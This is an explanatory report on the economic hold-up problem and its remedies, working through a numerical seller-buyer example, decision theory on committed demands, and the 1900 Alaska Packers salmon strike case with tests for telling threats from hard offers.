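# The hold-up problem and what its remedies offer AI agents facing committed demands

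## What hold-up is and why the sunk investor gives in

The hold-up problem, a standard topic in the economics of contracts, arises when one party spends money on something that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it. The other party then demands most of the value, knowing that the first cannot get its money back. Economists care about this mostly because an investor who expects the demand doesn't invest, and the two sides lose a project that could have left both better off.

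Suppose a seller owns a unit that one buyer values at 10. The seller can adapt the unit for this buyer at a cost of 8, which raises its value to the buyer to 22. Adapting is worthwhile because it adds 12 of value, a net gain of 4. Nobody else wants the unit, adapted or not. The buyer sees whether the seller has adapted it and then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a final price that the seller can only accept or reject. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran this game in euros with people in a laboratory in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to AI agents in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*.

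Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, starting at the last move and working back to the first, with each player choosing what is best for it at every step. The seller moves last. Suppose it has adapted the unit and the buyer offers 1. If the seller accepts, it ends at 1 − 8 = −7. If it rejects, it keeps a unit that nobody else wants and ends at −8, so it accepts. The buyer can work this out, so it has no reason to offer more than 1. An offer of 0 would leave the seller indifferent, so a careful buyer offers the smallest whole amount above it. The same reasoning holds for the unadapted unit, which the buyer also gets for 1.

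| Seller's first move | Reply to an offer of 1 | Seller ends with | Buyer ends with | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapts | Accepts | −7 | 21 | 14 |
| Adapts | Rejects | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Does not adapt | Accepts | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Does not adapt | Rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seller's revenue is 1 whether or not it adapts the unit. Adapting costs 8, which would leave it with −7 instead of 1, so it doesn't adapt. The two parties end up with 10 in total when they could have had 14.

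The buyer loses by this too. At a price of 11 for the adapted unit, the seller would end with 3 and the buyer with 11, each 2 better off than without the adaptation. A buyer who understands the game would promise 11 in advance. But once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer gains 10 by breaking the promise, and a seller who anticipates this ignores the promise. Balkenborg, Kaplan and Miller (2010), in *A simple economic teaching experiment on the hold-up problem*, designed a classroom version of the game partly so that students would encounter this problem with non-binding commitments.

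### What makes the seller vulnerable

The seller's 8 is a relation-specific investment, meaning spending that is worth much more with one partner than with anyone else. The economist Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists physical equipment, location, human skill, capacity dedicated to one customer, brand names and timing as forms of such investment. Some specificity builds up without anyone deciding on it, as when staff learn a customer's ways on the job and the knowledge has little use elsewhere.

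How much the other side can take depends on the quasi-rent, which is the part of an asset's return, once its cost is sunk, that exceeds what the asset would earn in its next best use. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press and leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over time, comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Elsewhere the press would earn only $1,000 a day, so the quasi-rent is 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day. But a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, so the first publisher can take at most about $2,000 a day. Klein and his co-authors call this smaller amount the appropriable part of the quasi-rent.

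At a price just above $3,500, the owner recovers about $2,000 of its daily $4,000. The owner loses heavily but still does better than it would by hauling the press away for $1,000. The seller in the running example has no second customer, so any price it hoped to get for the adapted unit is entirely quasi-rent, and the buyer can take nearly all of it.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't find another press by tonight loses a great deal if this one stops, so the owner can invent a breakdown or claim high maintenance costs to get a better rate. Klein and colleagues point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't, and suggest that this is because a book can wait. The machines may be much the same in both trades, but the newspaper's deadline makes it more dependent on whoever owns the press.

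None of this would matter much if the parties could write down in advance what each owes the other, but their contract is incomplete. An incomplete contract leaves out some contingencies or depends on facts no court can check. Williamson attributes the omissions to bounded rationality, since nobody can think of everything that might happen over a long and complicated deal. In the running example, the problem is that the adaptation is unverifiable, so both parties can see it but neither can prove it to a court. A contract that promised "11 if adapted, 1 if not" would be useless, because the buyer could deny the adaptation and the seller could claim one that never took place.

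A flat price of 11 doesn't solve the problem either. The seller would keep 11 if it didn't adapt and only 3 if it did, so it wouldn't adapt, and a buyer who foresees that won't agree to pay 11 for a unit worth 10. A lower price might get the buyer to sign, but the seller would still save 8 by not adapting. The investment in this example is both unverifiable and relation-specific, a combination that the economists Che and Sákovics single out as making hold-up particularly hard to overcome.

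Verifiable terms don't always protect the investor either. As Klein and colleagues observe, a party can break an enforceable contract and use the delay of a lawsuit as leverage. The press owner who threatens to remove the press is acting illegally, but a newspaper facing several days without an edition may still pay.

### The transfer and the waste

The term "hold-up" covers two different losses that are easy to confuse. One is a transfer. Suppose a naive seller adapts the unit, expecting a fair price, but then gets only 1 and ends up 7 out of pocket. The buyer has taken value that the seller had counted on. This may seem unjust, but the buyer has the adapted unit, and together the two hold 14, the most this game allows.

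A seller who isn't naive leaves the unit unadapted, so the pair end with 10 and the missing 4 is wasted. This is underinvestment, the failure to make a worthwhile investment because the investor foresees hold-up. *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) explains that a party that expects to lose part of the return on a specific investment has less reason to make it. It notes that theoretical models often assume the party loses half the return, which is milder than the running example, where the buyer names the price and takes almost everything. Other bargaining rules would change the size of the loss.

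The two losses tend to displace each other, which makes evidence of hold-up hard to interpret. When investors foresee hold-up well, they stay away, so an observer finds few outrageous demands, and the many investments that nobody made are hard to count. When they foresee it badly, they invest anyway, and the observer finds quarrels over money but little waste. Richard Brooks writes in *The holdup game* that the theory defines hold-up well, usually as underinvestment, but that actual instances remain elusive. A documented case of one firm squeezing another is therefore weaker evidence of economic damage than it seems.

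Anticipating hold-up wastes resources in other ways too. Klein and colleagues mention standby facilities that publishers would otherwise not find worth having, larger inventories, and a preference for less specialised equipment that doesn't lock its owner in. They also apply the point to private investment in politically unstable countries, where the government can change the terms after the investor has built.

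Even in theory, the prediction of underinvestment depends on the seller having one chance to invest and the parties having one chance to settle. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that sufficiently patient parties need not underinvest.

### Where the idea came from

A hold-up is ordinarily a robbery, and the word first suggested armed men stopping trains and coaches. By the early twentieth century Americans were also using it for legal extortion. Brooks cites the economist John Commons, who in 1924 applied it to bargains that were legal but close to indecent. Lawyers used the word too. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup*, finds it in Arthur Corbin's treatise on contracts and thinks Victor Goldberg may have been the first to use it in the economics of contracts.

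The idea behind it was already circulating when Goldberg wrote. Williamson had asked in 1971 why a firm would make a component itself when it could buy one, and he developed his answer in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). He argued that many suppliers bid for the work before the contract, but once one of them has invested in assets it can't redeploy, that supplier and the buyer largely have only each other, and competition no longer keeps the price in check. In UBS's *Oliver Williamson*, Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate who built on Williamson's work, gives the example of a coal mine. Any power company could build a plant beside the mine, but after one does, the mine and that plant have to deal with each other.

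*Regulation and Administered Contracts* (Goldberg, 1976) approaches hold-up through public utilities. It treats regulation as a kind of long-term collective contract and argues that economists had overstated the case against it. The victim is the utility's customer. A firm can choose among several sites and suppliers before it builds, but afterwards it is more or less stuck with the local supplier, which can then "hold up" the firm. Regulation that guarantees service protects such a customer. Besides supplying the term, Goldberg showed that many arrangements, from stockpiling and insurance to mergers, could serve the same protective purpose.

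Klein and colleagues credited both men and used the appropriable quasi-rent to measure the potential for hold-up. They predicted that as this rent grows, the cost of protecting it by contract generally rises faster than the cost of owning the asset, so firms merge more often. Of the examples they gave in support, the dealings between General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body became the most famous and the most disputed. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Williamson argued that merging moves the problem inside the firm without wholly removing it. A buyer that acquires its supplier may promise to leave the supplier's earnings alone and to interfere only when both gain, but it now controls the accounts, and nothing makes it keep its word.

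### Why accepting is the rational reply

The backward induction relied on the seller comparing −7 with −8 at its last move and ignoring how it got there. Under causal decision theory, a single agent follows this as a general rule and chooses the act whose causal consequences from now on are best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory ranks acts by expected utility, using probabilities that reflect what an act would cause and ignore what it is merely evidence for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, describes the procedure as imagining the world exactly as it is at the moment of acting, changing only the act, and working out what follows.

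By the time the seller is offered 1, it has already spent 8 adapting the unit. The 8 is lost whether it accepts or refuses, so it is choosing between 1 and 0. Ordinary business advice to ignore sunk costs leads to the same conclusion. At this last step the seller is playing what game theorists call an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. A forum post, *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, works through a 100-dollar example in which a responder who follows causal decision theory takes any positive amount, so the proposer offers one cent.

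A seller would do better if the buyer knew it would reject any offer below 11. The buyer's best offer would then be 11, and the seller could safely adapt and earn 3. But the benefit comes entirely from what the buyer believes before it names the price. A seller that decides to refuse only after hearing the offer of 1 ends up with −8, so causal decision theory advises against refusing.

Some philosophers take the complaint as a reason to change the theory. In a critical review, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes one alternative, functional decision theory, whose proponents judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it. In a blackmail case, functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay and letting the secret come out. A defender of causal decision theory can answer that the blackmailer has already made the demand by then, so refusing only brings ruin.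 Both sides agree that paying is better for the victim once the demand has been made, but they disagree about whether the choice should be judged from that point.

### The likeness to a committed demand, and its first limit

The blackmail case is close to a committed demand, which is a demand whose maker has made itself unable to back down. Suppose someone builds a device that will destroy a thing worth 22 to its owner unless the owner pays 21, and nobody, including the builder, can switch it off. An owner who follows causal decision theory pays, because paying leaves the owner with 1 and refusing leaves 0. The same margin of 1 led the seller to accept.

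In both situations, something is already fixed when the agent's turn comes, either the spent 8 or the armed device. The agent takes it as given and picks the lesser loss. The other party makes its demand because it can predict this response. An agent that reliably chooses by the consequences of its present act is an attractive target for anyone who can arrange the situation beforehand.

In hold-up, though, the victim moves first. The seller exposes itself to the demand by spending the 8 before the buyer has done anything. It can avoid the demand by not adapting, but it then gives up the gain of 4. The owner facing the device has no such earlier decision to reconsider, apart from owning something valuable.

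The buyer needs no prior commitment, because offering 1 is its best move when the rules allow it a single final price. The builder of the device must commit in advance, because otherwise the owner could refuse and the builder would gain nothing by carrying out the destruction. Preventing people from binding themselves in advance would therefore disarm the device, but a buyer with the last word on price would still offer 1.

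## How bargaining power and the ability to commit decide the loss

The seller in the running example left the unit unadapted because the buyer named the price. Suppose instead that the two bargain, and the seller gets a fixed fraction b of the unit's value to the buyer, which economists call the seller's bargaining share. The seller ends with 10b if it leaves the unit plain and 22b − 8 if it adapts the unit. It adapts if 12b is at least 8, which means b is at least two thirds.

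Equal splitting, which Klein describes as a common assumption in theoretical models, therefore still fails. The seller would get 11 for the adapted unit and keep 3 after its costs, but it would get 5 for a plain unit with no adaptation cost. The share it needs is the cost of adapting divided by the value added. If the adaptation added 20 for the same cost of 8, a share of 0.4 would be enough, so equal splitting blocks only investments that add less than twice their cost.

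If the seller names the price, b is 1 and hold-up disappears. A seller that adapts charges 22, or slightly less, and ends with 14, compared with 10 if it doesn't adapt. This works because only the seller invests. If the buyer also had to spend money preparing its factory for the unit, the seller would take the return on that spending. The two sides' shares add up to 1, so raising one side's incentive to invest lowers the other's.

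The two-thirds condition also assumes a single chance to adapt. A smaller share can be enough in Che and Sákovics's model, which allows further investment until the parties settle. In the running example, the logic is roughly this. Suppose the two split equally and both expect the seller to adapt. If it hasn't yet, they can divide 10 today, or wait one round and have 22 less the cost of 8, which is 14. Patient parties wait, so the seller can no longer get 5 for a plain unit. It can get 3 by adapting now or 3 by adapting later, and it adapts now. The seller's share b of the full value of 22 has to cover its cost of 8, so b must be at least about 36 per cent.

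Patience doesn't guarantee this outcome. If both expect the seller never to adapt, they trade the plain unit at 5 and the seller has no reason to adapt. And if the buyer sets every price, the seller still has nothing to cover the cost of 8.

### Outside options

An outside option is what a party gets by dealing with someone else. A buyer's good outside option can make the seller's investment safe, though one might expect it to make the buyer bargain even harder.

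Suppose the two split the surplus equally, and the buyer could gain 12 by buying elsewhere. Under the outside option principle, which economists usually trace to work by Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in the 1980s, that option changes the price only if 12 is more than the buyer would get by bargaining. The seller then has to match it but need not offer more. Otherwise the seller can ignore the buyer's threat to leave, because it isn't credible.

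An adapted unit is worth 22, and half of that is 11, which is less than the 12 the buyer can get elsewhere. The seller must therefore give the buyer 12, and it keeps 10. A plain unit is worth only 10 to the buyer, so the buyer would go elsewhere and the seller would get nothing. Adapting costs the seller 8, which leaves it with a gain of 2, so it adapts. The buyer ends with 12 in either case, so the seller collects all the value its work adds above 12.

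The same calculation works for any option worth between 7 and 14. Below 7, the seller can earn more than 3 from a plain unit, so it doesn't adapt. Above 14, the seller doesn't adapt either, but nothing is lost, because the buyer does better elsewhere than the two could do together.

The result depends on how the bargaining works. If the parties instead split equally whatever exceeds the buyer's 12, the seller gets only half of 10, and 5 doesn't cover its cost. Binmore and his co-authors tied the choice between the two rules to why the parties settle. If they settle because delay is costly, the option only sets a minimum on what the buyer gets. If they settle because the talks might collapse and leave both with their alternatives, they split what exceeds those alternatives. An outside observer often can't tell which pressure is at work.

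Switching costs can also protect an investor. Macleod and Malcomson (1993), in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*, found that fixed-price contracts are efficient when the parties face switching costs they can't influence. A price agreed in advance stands as long as neither side would do better by leaving, so the parties renegotiate it only occasionally. This suits a seller who buys a machine that lowers production costs, because the seller keeps the saving.

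It doesn't help in the running example, where the seller's spending raises the value to someone else. Zhao makes the same distinction in *Theoretical Economics*. William Rogerson showed in 1992 that the parties can overcome hold-up completely if an investment affects only the investor's own payoff, and Zhao studies investments that affect the trading partner.

A seller may also gain from an outside option that the buyer can't see. In *Investments as Signals of Outside Options* (Goldlücke, 2011), only the seller knows how much of the value it could realise without the buyer. Investing makes the seller appear to have a good outside option, which gives it another reason to invest. But some trades fail because the buyer sometimes mistakes a seller with a strong outside option for a bluffer and offers too little.

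### Investment that the other side can't see

Secrecy about the investment itself has a similar effect. Suppose the roles in the running example are reversed, so the buyer can spend 8 to raise its own valuation from 10 to 22 and the seller names a single price. If the seller could see the valuation, it would charge that amount and the buyer would never invest. *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024) works through an example of this form in which the seller sees neither the investment nor the valuation.

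A price of 10 always sells, and a price of 22 sells only to a buyer who has invested. If the seller always charged 10, the buyer would always invest, and the seller would then prefer to charge 22. If the seller always charged 22, the buyer would never invest. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. The buyer invests with probability 10/22, about 45 per cent, which makes the two prices equally profitable to the seller. The seller charges 10 two thirds of the time, so the buyer's expected gain from investing is 8, which equals the cost of investing.

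The buyer nets nothing and the seller gets 10, for a total of 10, just as if the investment had been visible. The investment adds about 1.8 on average, but the pair lose the same amount on average because the sale falls through when the seller asks 22 of a buyer who hasn't invested.

This buyer would gain if it could bind itself to invest less often than it will later want to. If it could visibly commit to a probability just below 10/22, the seller would settle for a price of 10 and the buyer would keep about 1.8. It can't, because a sure price of 10 would tempt it to invest every time. Krähmer's main finding is that steeply rising costs can partly replace this commitment. Suppose the buyer pays, on top of the 8, a further cost equal to 4.4 times the square of the probability. Facing a price of 10, it now chooses 10/22 without having to commit, the seller is willing to charge 10, and the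 total rises to about 10.9, even though investing has become more expensive.

Repeated offers make a bigger difference. Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, let the seller make one offer after another. When little time passes between offers, the buyer invests efficiently, but the seller takes all the surplus. With these numbers, the total would approach the full 14, and the buyer would still end with nothing. Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016), in *Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency*, read Gul's result as showing that the loss from hold-up depends on how much the bargaining wastes. Rapid offers lose very few sales, unlike a single price offer. They also found that when both sides can invest in secret, the good still ends up with the party that values it more, and that party has invested the right amount.

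All of this holds only if the investor raises its own valuation. In the original example, a buyer who couldn't see whether the seller had adapted the unit would offer 1 either way, so the seller wouldn't adapt it.

### Who commits, when, and to what

So far nobody has been able to make a binding promise. Suppose that in the original game, where the buyer names the price, the buyer can bind itself before the seller acts to pay 9 for an adapted unit and 0 for a plain one. The seller then gets 9 − 8 = 1 if it adapts and 0 if it doesn't, so it adapts. The buyer ends with 13 instead of the original 9, capturing the whole net gain of 4 by giving up its freedom to choose the price later.

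A buyer who instead commits to pay nothing in any circumstances gains only 1 at best, because the seller hears of the commitment, leaves the unit plain, and may then hand it over for free. The commitment would hurt the seller only if the seller learned of it after adapting the unit, and by then the buyer can already get the unit for 1.

The seller can commit too. If the buyer knows that the seller will refuse anything below 21 for an adapted unit and below 9 for a plain one, the seller, rather than the buyer, in effect sets the price.

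| Commitment | Does the seller adapt? | Seller | Buyer | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Buyer: pay 9 if adapted, 0 if plain | Yes | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Buyer: pay 0 whatever happens | No | 0 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Seller: refuse less than 21 if adapted, 9 if plain | Yes | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Seller refuses less than 21 and adapts; buyer, unaware, has bound itself to pay at most 1 | Yes | −8 | 0 | −8 |

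The last row is the worst result in the table, and both sides reach it by taking the kind of step that benefits one side when the other doesn't take it. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) quotes Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. Schelling saw an advantage in being known to be out of reach, because a party that can't receive messages can't be deterred by the other side's commitment. If both sides make themselves unreachable, the unit goes unsold.

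No contract can enforce the buyer's promise of 9, because the adaptation cannot be verified. The buyer needs another way to commit, such as collateral, a valuable reputation, or a character that the seller can observe.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit depends on one person's ability to read another's character. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

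The lift corresponds to the seller's investment. The driver provides it first, and the traveller benefits and then decides what she gets in return. Once he is in the city, a traveller who follows causal decision theory gains nothing by paying. He can work this out in the desert, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there. He is in the same position as the buyer who wants to promise 11 but whom nobody believes.

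Suppose the driver is right 99 per cent of the time about honest and dishonest passengers alike. A traveller who will never pay gets left behind in 99 cases out of 100, an expected loss of $990,000. A traveller who will pay gets left behind by mistake in one case out of 100 and otherwise loses $1,000, an expected loss of $10,990. Being the sort of person who pays gives the lower expected loss as soon as the driver's accuracy is slightly above one half.

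Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that the traveller should pay on arrival, even if he never bound himself. Everyone agrees that he would bind himself beforehand if he could. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if this is rational, so is predictably acting as though he had, especially since real commitments take foresight and money. Some causal decision theorists disagree, holding that it can be rational to want to be bound and also rational, if unbound, to keep the $1,000.

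The economic lesson is the same on either view, because both sides agree that recognisable payers get lifts. Being recognised is hard. A buyer who would pay 9 out of good character alone gains nothing from it unless the seller can see that character before spending the 8.

### Paying in instalments

Where nobody can commit or read character, the buyer may still pay if it has more to lose by stopping payment. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, start from a game that is harsher than the running example because the buyer can enjoy the investment without paying anything. If the seller invests everything at once, it gets nothing back, so it doesn't invest. They then let the seller invest a little, wait for repayment, and invest a little more. If the buyer ever fails to repay, the seller stops investing for good.

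The buyer repays an instalment as long as doing so costs it less than the future gains it would lose by refusing. The arrangement therefore fails if the last instalment is known in advance. The buyer wouldn't repay that instalment, so the seller wouldn't make it. The one before then becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier instalment. Dividing the adaptation in the running example into eight stages costing 1 each would fail for this reason. The instalments must also shrink, because the remaining gains shrink as the investment nears completion, which weakens the threat of losing them.

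In the paper's numerical example, an investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer. The best total investment is 1, which leaves a surplus of 1 after costs. After each instalment there is a 10 per cent chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason. The first instalment is 0.20, and the next four are about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. The total approaches 0.81 but never exceeds it. If the relationship ends after one instalment, the pair have 70 per cent of the best possible surplus, and after five they have 91 per cent. A seller who invested once and then split the value equally would invest 0.25, for a surplus of 0.75.

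As the chance of a breakdown approaches zero, the surplus approaches its maximum. The buyer keeps all of it because it repays the seller only the cost of each instalment. The game also has equilibria in which neither party does anything, so cooperation can start only if both expect it.

An endless series of ever smaller payments isn't practical. Martin and Schlag (2020), in *Split it up to Create Incentives*, assume instead that the parties don't care about very small gains, which lets them solve hold-up by splitting the work into several steps taken in turn. Pitchford and Snyder compare staged payment to American government contracts for an indefinite quantity of work, in which the agency can stop after any stage. Each stage must still be visible to the buyer and worth something by itself, so a unit that is useless until the seller has fully adapted it can't be financed this way.

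### When the demand comes first

In every case so far, the party at risk could stay out, so the buyer gained almost nothing from a known commitment to harshness. The owner can't stay out when facing the previous section's device, which destroys a thing worth 22 unless its owner pays 21. The device's builder therefore profits from harshness, but only if the owner knows about it.

Staying out doesn't help the owner, because getting rid of the thing in advance would cost 22 to avoid a loss of 21. Most of the remedies above don't apply here either, because there is no new value to share and the builder wants no further instalments that the owner could threaten to stop. The owner can only change what the builder expects, for instance by being known to refuse, which is the idea behind the refusal rules discussed towards the end of this report. Deciding whether a real demand is closer to the buyer's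 low offer or to the device takes care, and people disagree about the salmon fishermen's strike in the next section.

Many demands of this second kind arise in international conflict. Wolitzky describes a claimant who establishes facts on the ground, such as military installations on contested islands, and a responder who must either accept them or start a damaging fight. In his model, the claimant takes some amount of a pie of size 1, possibly more than the whole pie, and the responder sees only a noisy signal of how much. A fight destroys the pie for both.

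In every equilibrium except those in which the responder always fights, the claimant takes exactly the whole pie. The responder is then indifferent between fighting and giving in, and gives in unless the signal looks too bad. It can't give in every time, because the claimant would then take even more. If the error in the signal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pie, Wolitzky's condition implies a 4 to 5 per cent chance of a fight, even though both sides fully know each other's preferences.

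Repetition helps the responder only under certain conditions. If both sides see the same signal, the responder can set a threshold and fight whenever the signal crosses it, which deters large claims. The responder enforces the threshold because letting a crossing pass risks permanent conflict. If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant can't tell a justified fight from an arbitrary one, and Wolitzky finds that, for a large class of strategies, nothing deters the claimant from taking everything.

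## Threat or hard offer: the salmon fishermen's demand of 1900

The buyer who offers 1 for an adapted unit and the builder of the armed device each leave their victim a margin of 1, yet most people would call only the device a threat. A threat is a conditional announcement of harm that its maker would have no reason to cause if they couldn't announce it. A hard offer proposes a trade on poor terms, backed only by refusing to trade. It's often hard to tell which one a demand is, and lawyers still argue about a 1900 strike at an Alaskan salmon cannery.

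### The strike at Pyramid Harbor

In *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided the fishermen's claim for higher pay. In San Francisco in March 1900, the men agreed to sail to Pyramid Harbor in Alaska, work for the Alaska Packers' Association for the season, and sail back. Each would get $50 plus two cents for every red salmon he helped to catch. In April, 21 of them signed further papers that set their fixed pay at $60.

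The company had about $150,000 invested in a cannery at Pyramid Harbor. The men arrived, began unloading the ship and fitting up the cannery, and on 19 May stopped work together. They told the superintendent they would go back to San Francisco unless their fixed pay rose to $100. The place was remote and the short season was just opening, so the company couldn't find anyone to replace them. Three days later the superintendent had his clerk copy the old contracts with $100 in place of the $50 and $60, and the men signed. He testified that he had told them he had no authority to change their contracts.

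The company could choose among many crews in San Francisco, but at Pyramid Harbor in May it had only this one. The increase for the 21 men on $60 came to $840, which was small compared with the loss from a cannery standing idle all season without a catch.

When the men returned, the company refused to pay the extra. The men took the original amounts, signed releases, and later sued. The trial court upheld the new contract. It thought the men had got reasonable pay, the company had got the use of its cannery, and the men probably couldn't have paid damages for leaving.

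The Ninth Circuit reversed this. A contract needs consideration, something each side gives in return for the other's promise, and the men had offered only the work they already owed. In a passage that Occidental College's *Case brief* reprints, the judges quoted an earlier court's view that enforcing such a promise would "offer a premium upon bad faith".

### Whether the men had a grievance

At trial the men said they had asked for more because the company's nets were defective. Bad nets would have cost them money, since part of their pay depended on the catch. The evidence conflicted, and the trial judge did not believe them. He reasoned that the company was highly unlikely to hand out rotten nets because its profits depended on its cannery. The Ninth Circuit deferred to this finding because the trial judge had seen and heard the witnesses.

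Threedy (2001), in *A Fish Story*, argues that the judge's assumption decided the point. He didn't consider that there could be too many fish, or that the cannery might be skimping on equipment. Both are plausible. Salmon packers had formed the association in the early 1890s, when they were already canning more than they could sell.

H2O's *A note about Alaska Packers v. Domenico* quotes Threedy's summary of several other readings of the case. In one, the nets may have been fine for Pyramid Harbor but unlike those used elsewhere, and the men, most of them new to Alaska and not fluent in English, misjudged them. Threedy also questions whether the company was at the men's mercy, and considers changes in the labour market as a source of their discontent. Most legal analysis of the case accepts the court's version of the facts, so it is better evidence of how the law treats those facts than of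 what happened in 1900.

### Three tests

The baseline test compares the target's position with what it would have been if the other party didn't exist. Suppose a blackmailer demands money to keep quiet about an embarrassing secret. Without the blackmailer, the victim would have kept both the secret and the money, so the demand is a threat.

Under the counterfactual test, a demand is a threat if the target would gain from being known to refuse, and an offer if the target would lose. A blackmailer who expects a refusal has no reason to approach the victim, so the victim gains from that reputation. A shopkeeper who expects a refusal doesn't offer the goods, and a customer who wanted them goes without.

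In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the law professor Elhauge (2016) proposes a contrivance test, under which a threat is contrived if the speaker would not have done the threatened act if making a threat had been impossible. Most blackmailers would gain nothing by publishing the secret if they couldn't sell their silence, so their threats are contrived. If the speaker would have acted anyway, Elhauge calls the message an uncontrived warning and argues that it can only benefit the two parties.

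| Case | Would the target be better off without the other party? | Would it gain from being known to refuse? | Would the threatened act happen if no threat were possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmailer with no other use for the secret | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporter who would otherwise publish the secret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Builder of the armed device | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fishermen, on the court's findings | Judged in May, no; judged in March, yes | Yes | No |
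| Fishermen, if a rival had offered them $90 | Judged in May, no; judged in March, yes | No | Yes |
| Buyer who offers 1 for the adapted unit | Judged after adapting, no; judged before, yes | Depends on what the seller refuses | Probably not |

The baseline test gives a different result from the other two in the reporter's case. The victim would be better off if the reporter didn't exist, but refusing to pay only leads to publication. Elhauge thinks the law may still have reason to void such a bargain, because the bargain keeps information from third parties who have an interest in it.

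For the fishermen's demand, the result of the baseline test depends on the date used. In May the company was better off with these men at $100 than with nobody. But if these men had not been available in March, it would presumably have hired others at about the original pay.

The contrivance test depends on what the men would have done if they had been unable to make the demand. Going home meant losing the season's wages, paying for their own passage and risking a claim for damages. Elhauge concludes from the court's findings that they would have kept working, so the threat was contrived. The counterfactual test gives the same result, because men who expected a refusal had nothing to gain by stopping work, so a company known to refuse would have avoided the stoppage.

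Elhauge then changes one fact by supposing that another firm offers the men $90 once they reach Alaska. They still can't pay damages for leaving, so they would leave if the contract couldn't be renegotiated. A company known to refuse renegotiation would lose its crew, whereas a new contract at $100 would leave both sides better off than if the men left.

Bad nets wouldn't necessarily have had the same effect as a rival's offer. Fixed pay and a poor catch may still have been better than an unpaid trip home, so the men could have contrived the threat to leave even if their grievance was real. Their better argument would be that the company had already failed to keep its side of the bargain if it supplied rotten nets.

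### Where hold-up falls

Once the seller in the running example has adapted the unit, the buyer's offer of 1 leaves it slightly better off than if the buyer didn't exist. Before adapting, the seller would have 0 without the buyer, and adapting and then accepting 1 leaves it 7 worse off than that. Whether the price counts as an offer or a loss therefore depends on whether it is compared with the seller's position before or after the investment.

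Judging from the earlier date doesn't settle the matter either. A seller that foresees the low price leaves the unit plain and ends with 1, more than the 0 it would have without the buyer. Under the baseline test, the naive seller is harmed but this one is not, even though the buyer and seller together have lost a gain of 4.

The result of the counterfactual test depends on what the seller is known to refuse. A seller known to refuse all dealings with this buyer gets 0 instead of 1, while one known to refuse any price below 11 adapts the unit and ends with 3. The owner facing the armed device gains from refusing to pay anything, because the builder then has no reason to build the device and the owner keeps 22.

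It seems better to count a demand as a threat only if the target would gain by refusing to deal at all. By that standard the buyer's low price is a hard offer, even when it ruins the seller. One could instead call it a threat because the seller would gain by refusing poor terms, but that is true of most bargaining, including over the plain unit, so nearly every low bid would then be a threat.

The contrivance test is harder to apply. A shop that refuses to sell below the market price can sell to the next customer, which explains its refusal. The buyer gains nothing by refusing an adapted unit that it values at 22, and it would rather pay 11 than go without, so its refusal to pay more than 1 looks contrived. But Elhauge's argument about changed contracts assumes that the parties go back to the original contract if nobody can make a threat, and here they have no agreed price to go back to.

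Suppose instead that a court could verify the adaptation and the parties had signed a contract at a price of 11. The buyer would gain 11 under the contract, 21 if the seller gave in to a price of 1, and nothing if it walked away, so a threat to walk away would be contrived. The Alaska company likewise had the men's pay in writing, which made its case easier than the seller's.

### Why the choice of baseline is disputed

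We can't distinguish extortion from trade by payoffs alone. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay on threats between agents, describes a case in which Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Both are better off if Bob pays than if she presses it, just as a buyer and seller are both better off agreeing on a price than failing to trade.

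The essay separates the cases by a "default option", which it describes as vague. The default could be defined as what each party would do if it were only maximising its own utility. Under that definition, a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency would technically be extortion, since a pure egoist wouldn't help, even though most people are better off with such a law and regard it as legitimate.

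Each side also has reason to misdescribe the default. Striking workers gain if the employer believes they would leave anyway, and the employer gains if a court believes they would have stayed. The fishermen's claim about the nets could have been true, or it could have been a misdescription of this kind.

Some writers include morality in the baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick counted a proposal as a threat if it left the target worse off than the expected course of events, where "expected" covered both what was likely and what morality required. On that view, fishermen with a $90 offer elsewhere could still be making a threat if they ought to keep their word. Elhauge objects that this approach leads to more immoral conduct, because if the law refused to enforce the men's new contract, they would break the old one and leave for $90.

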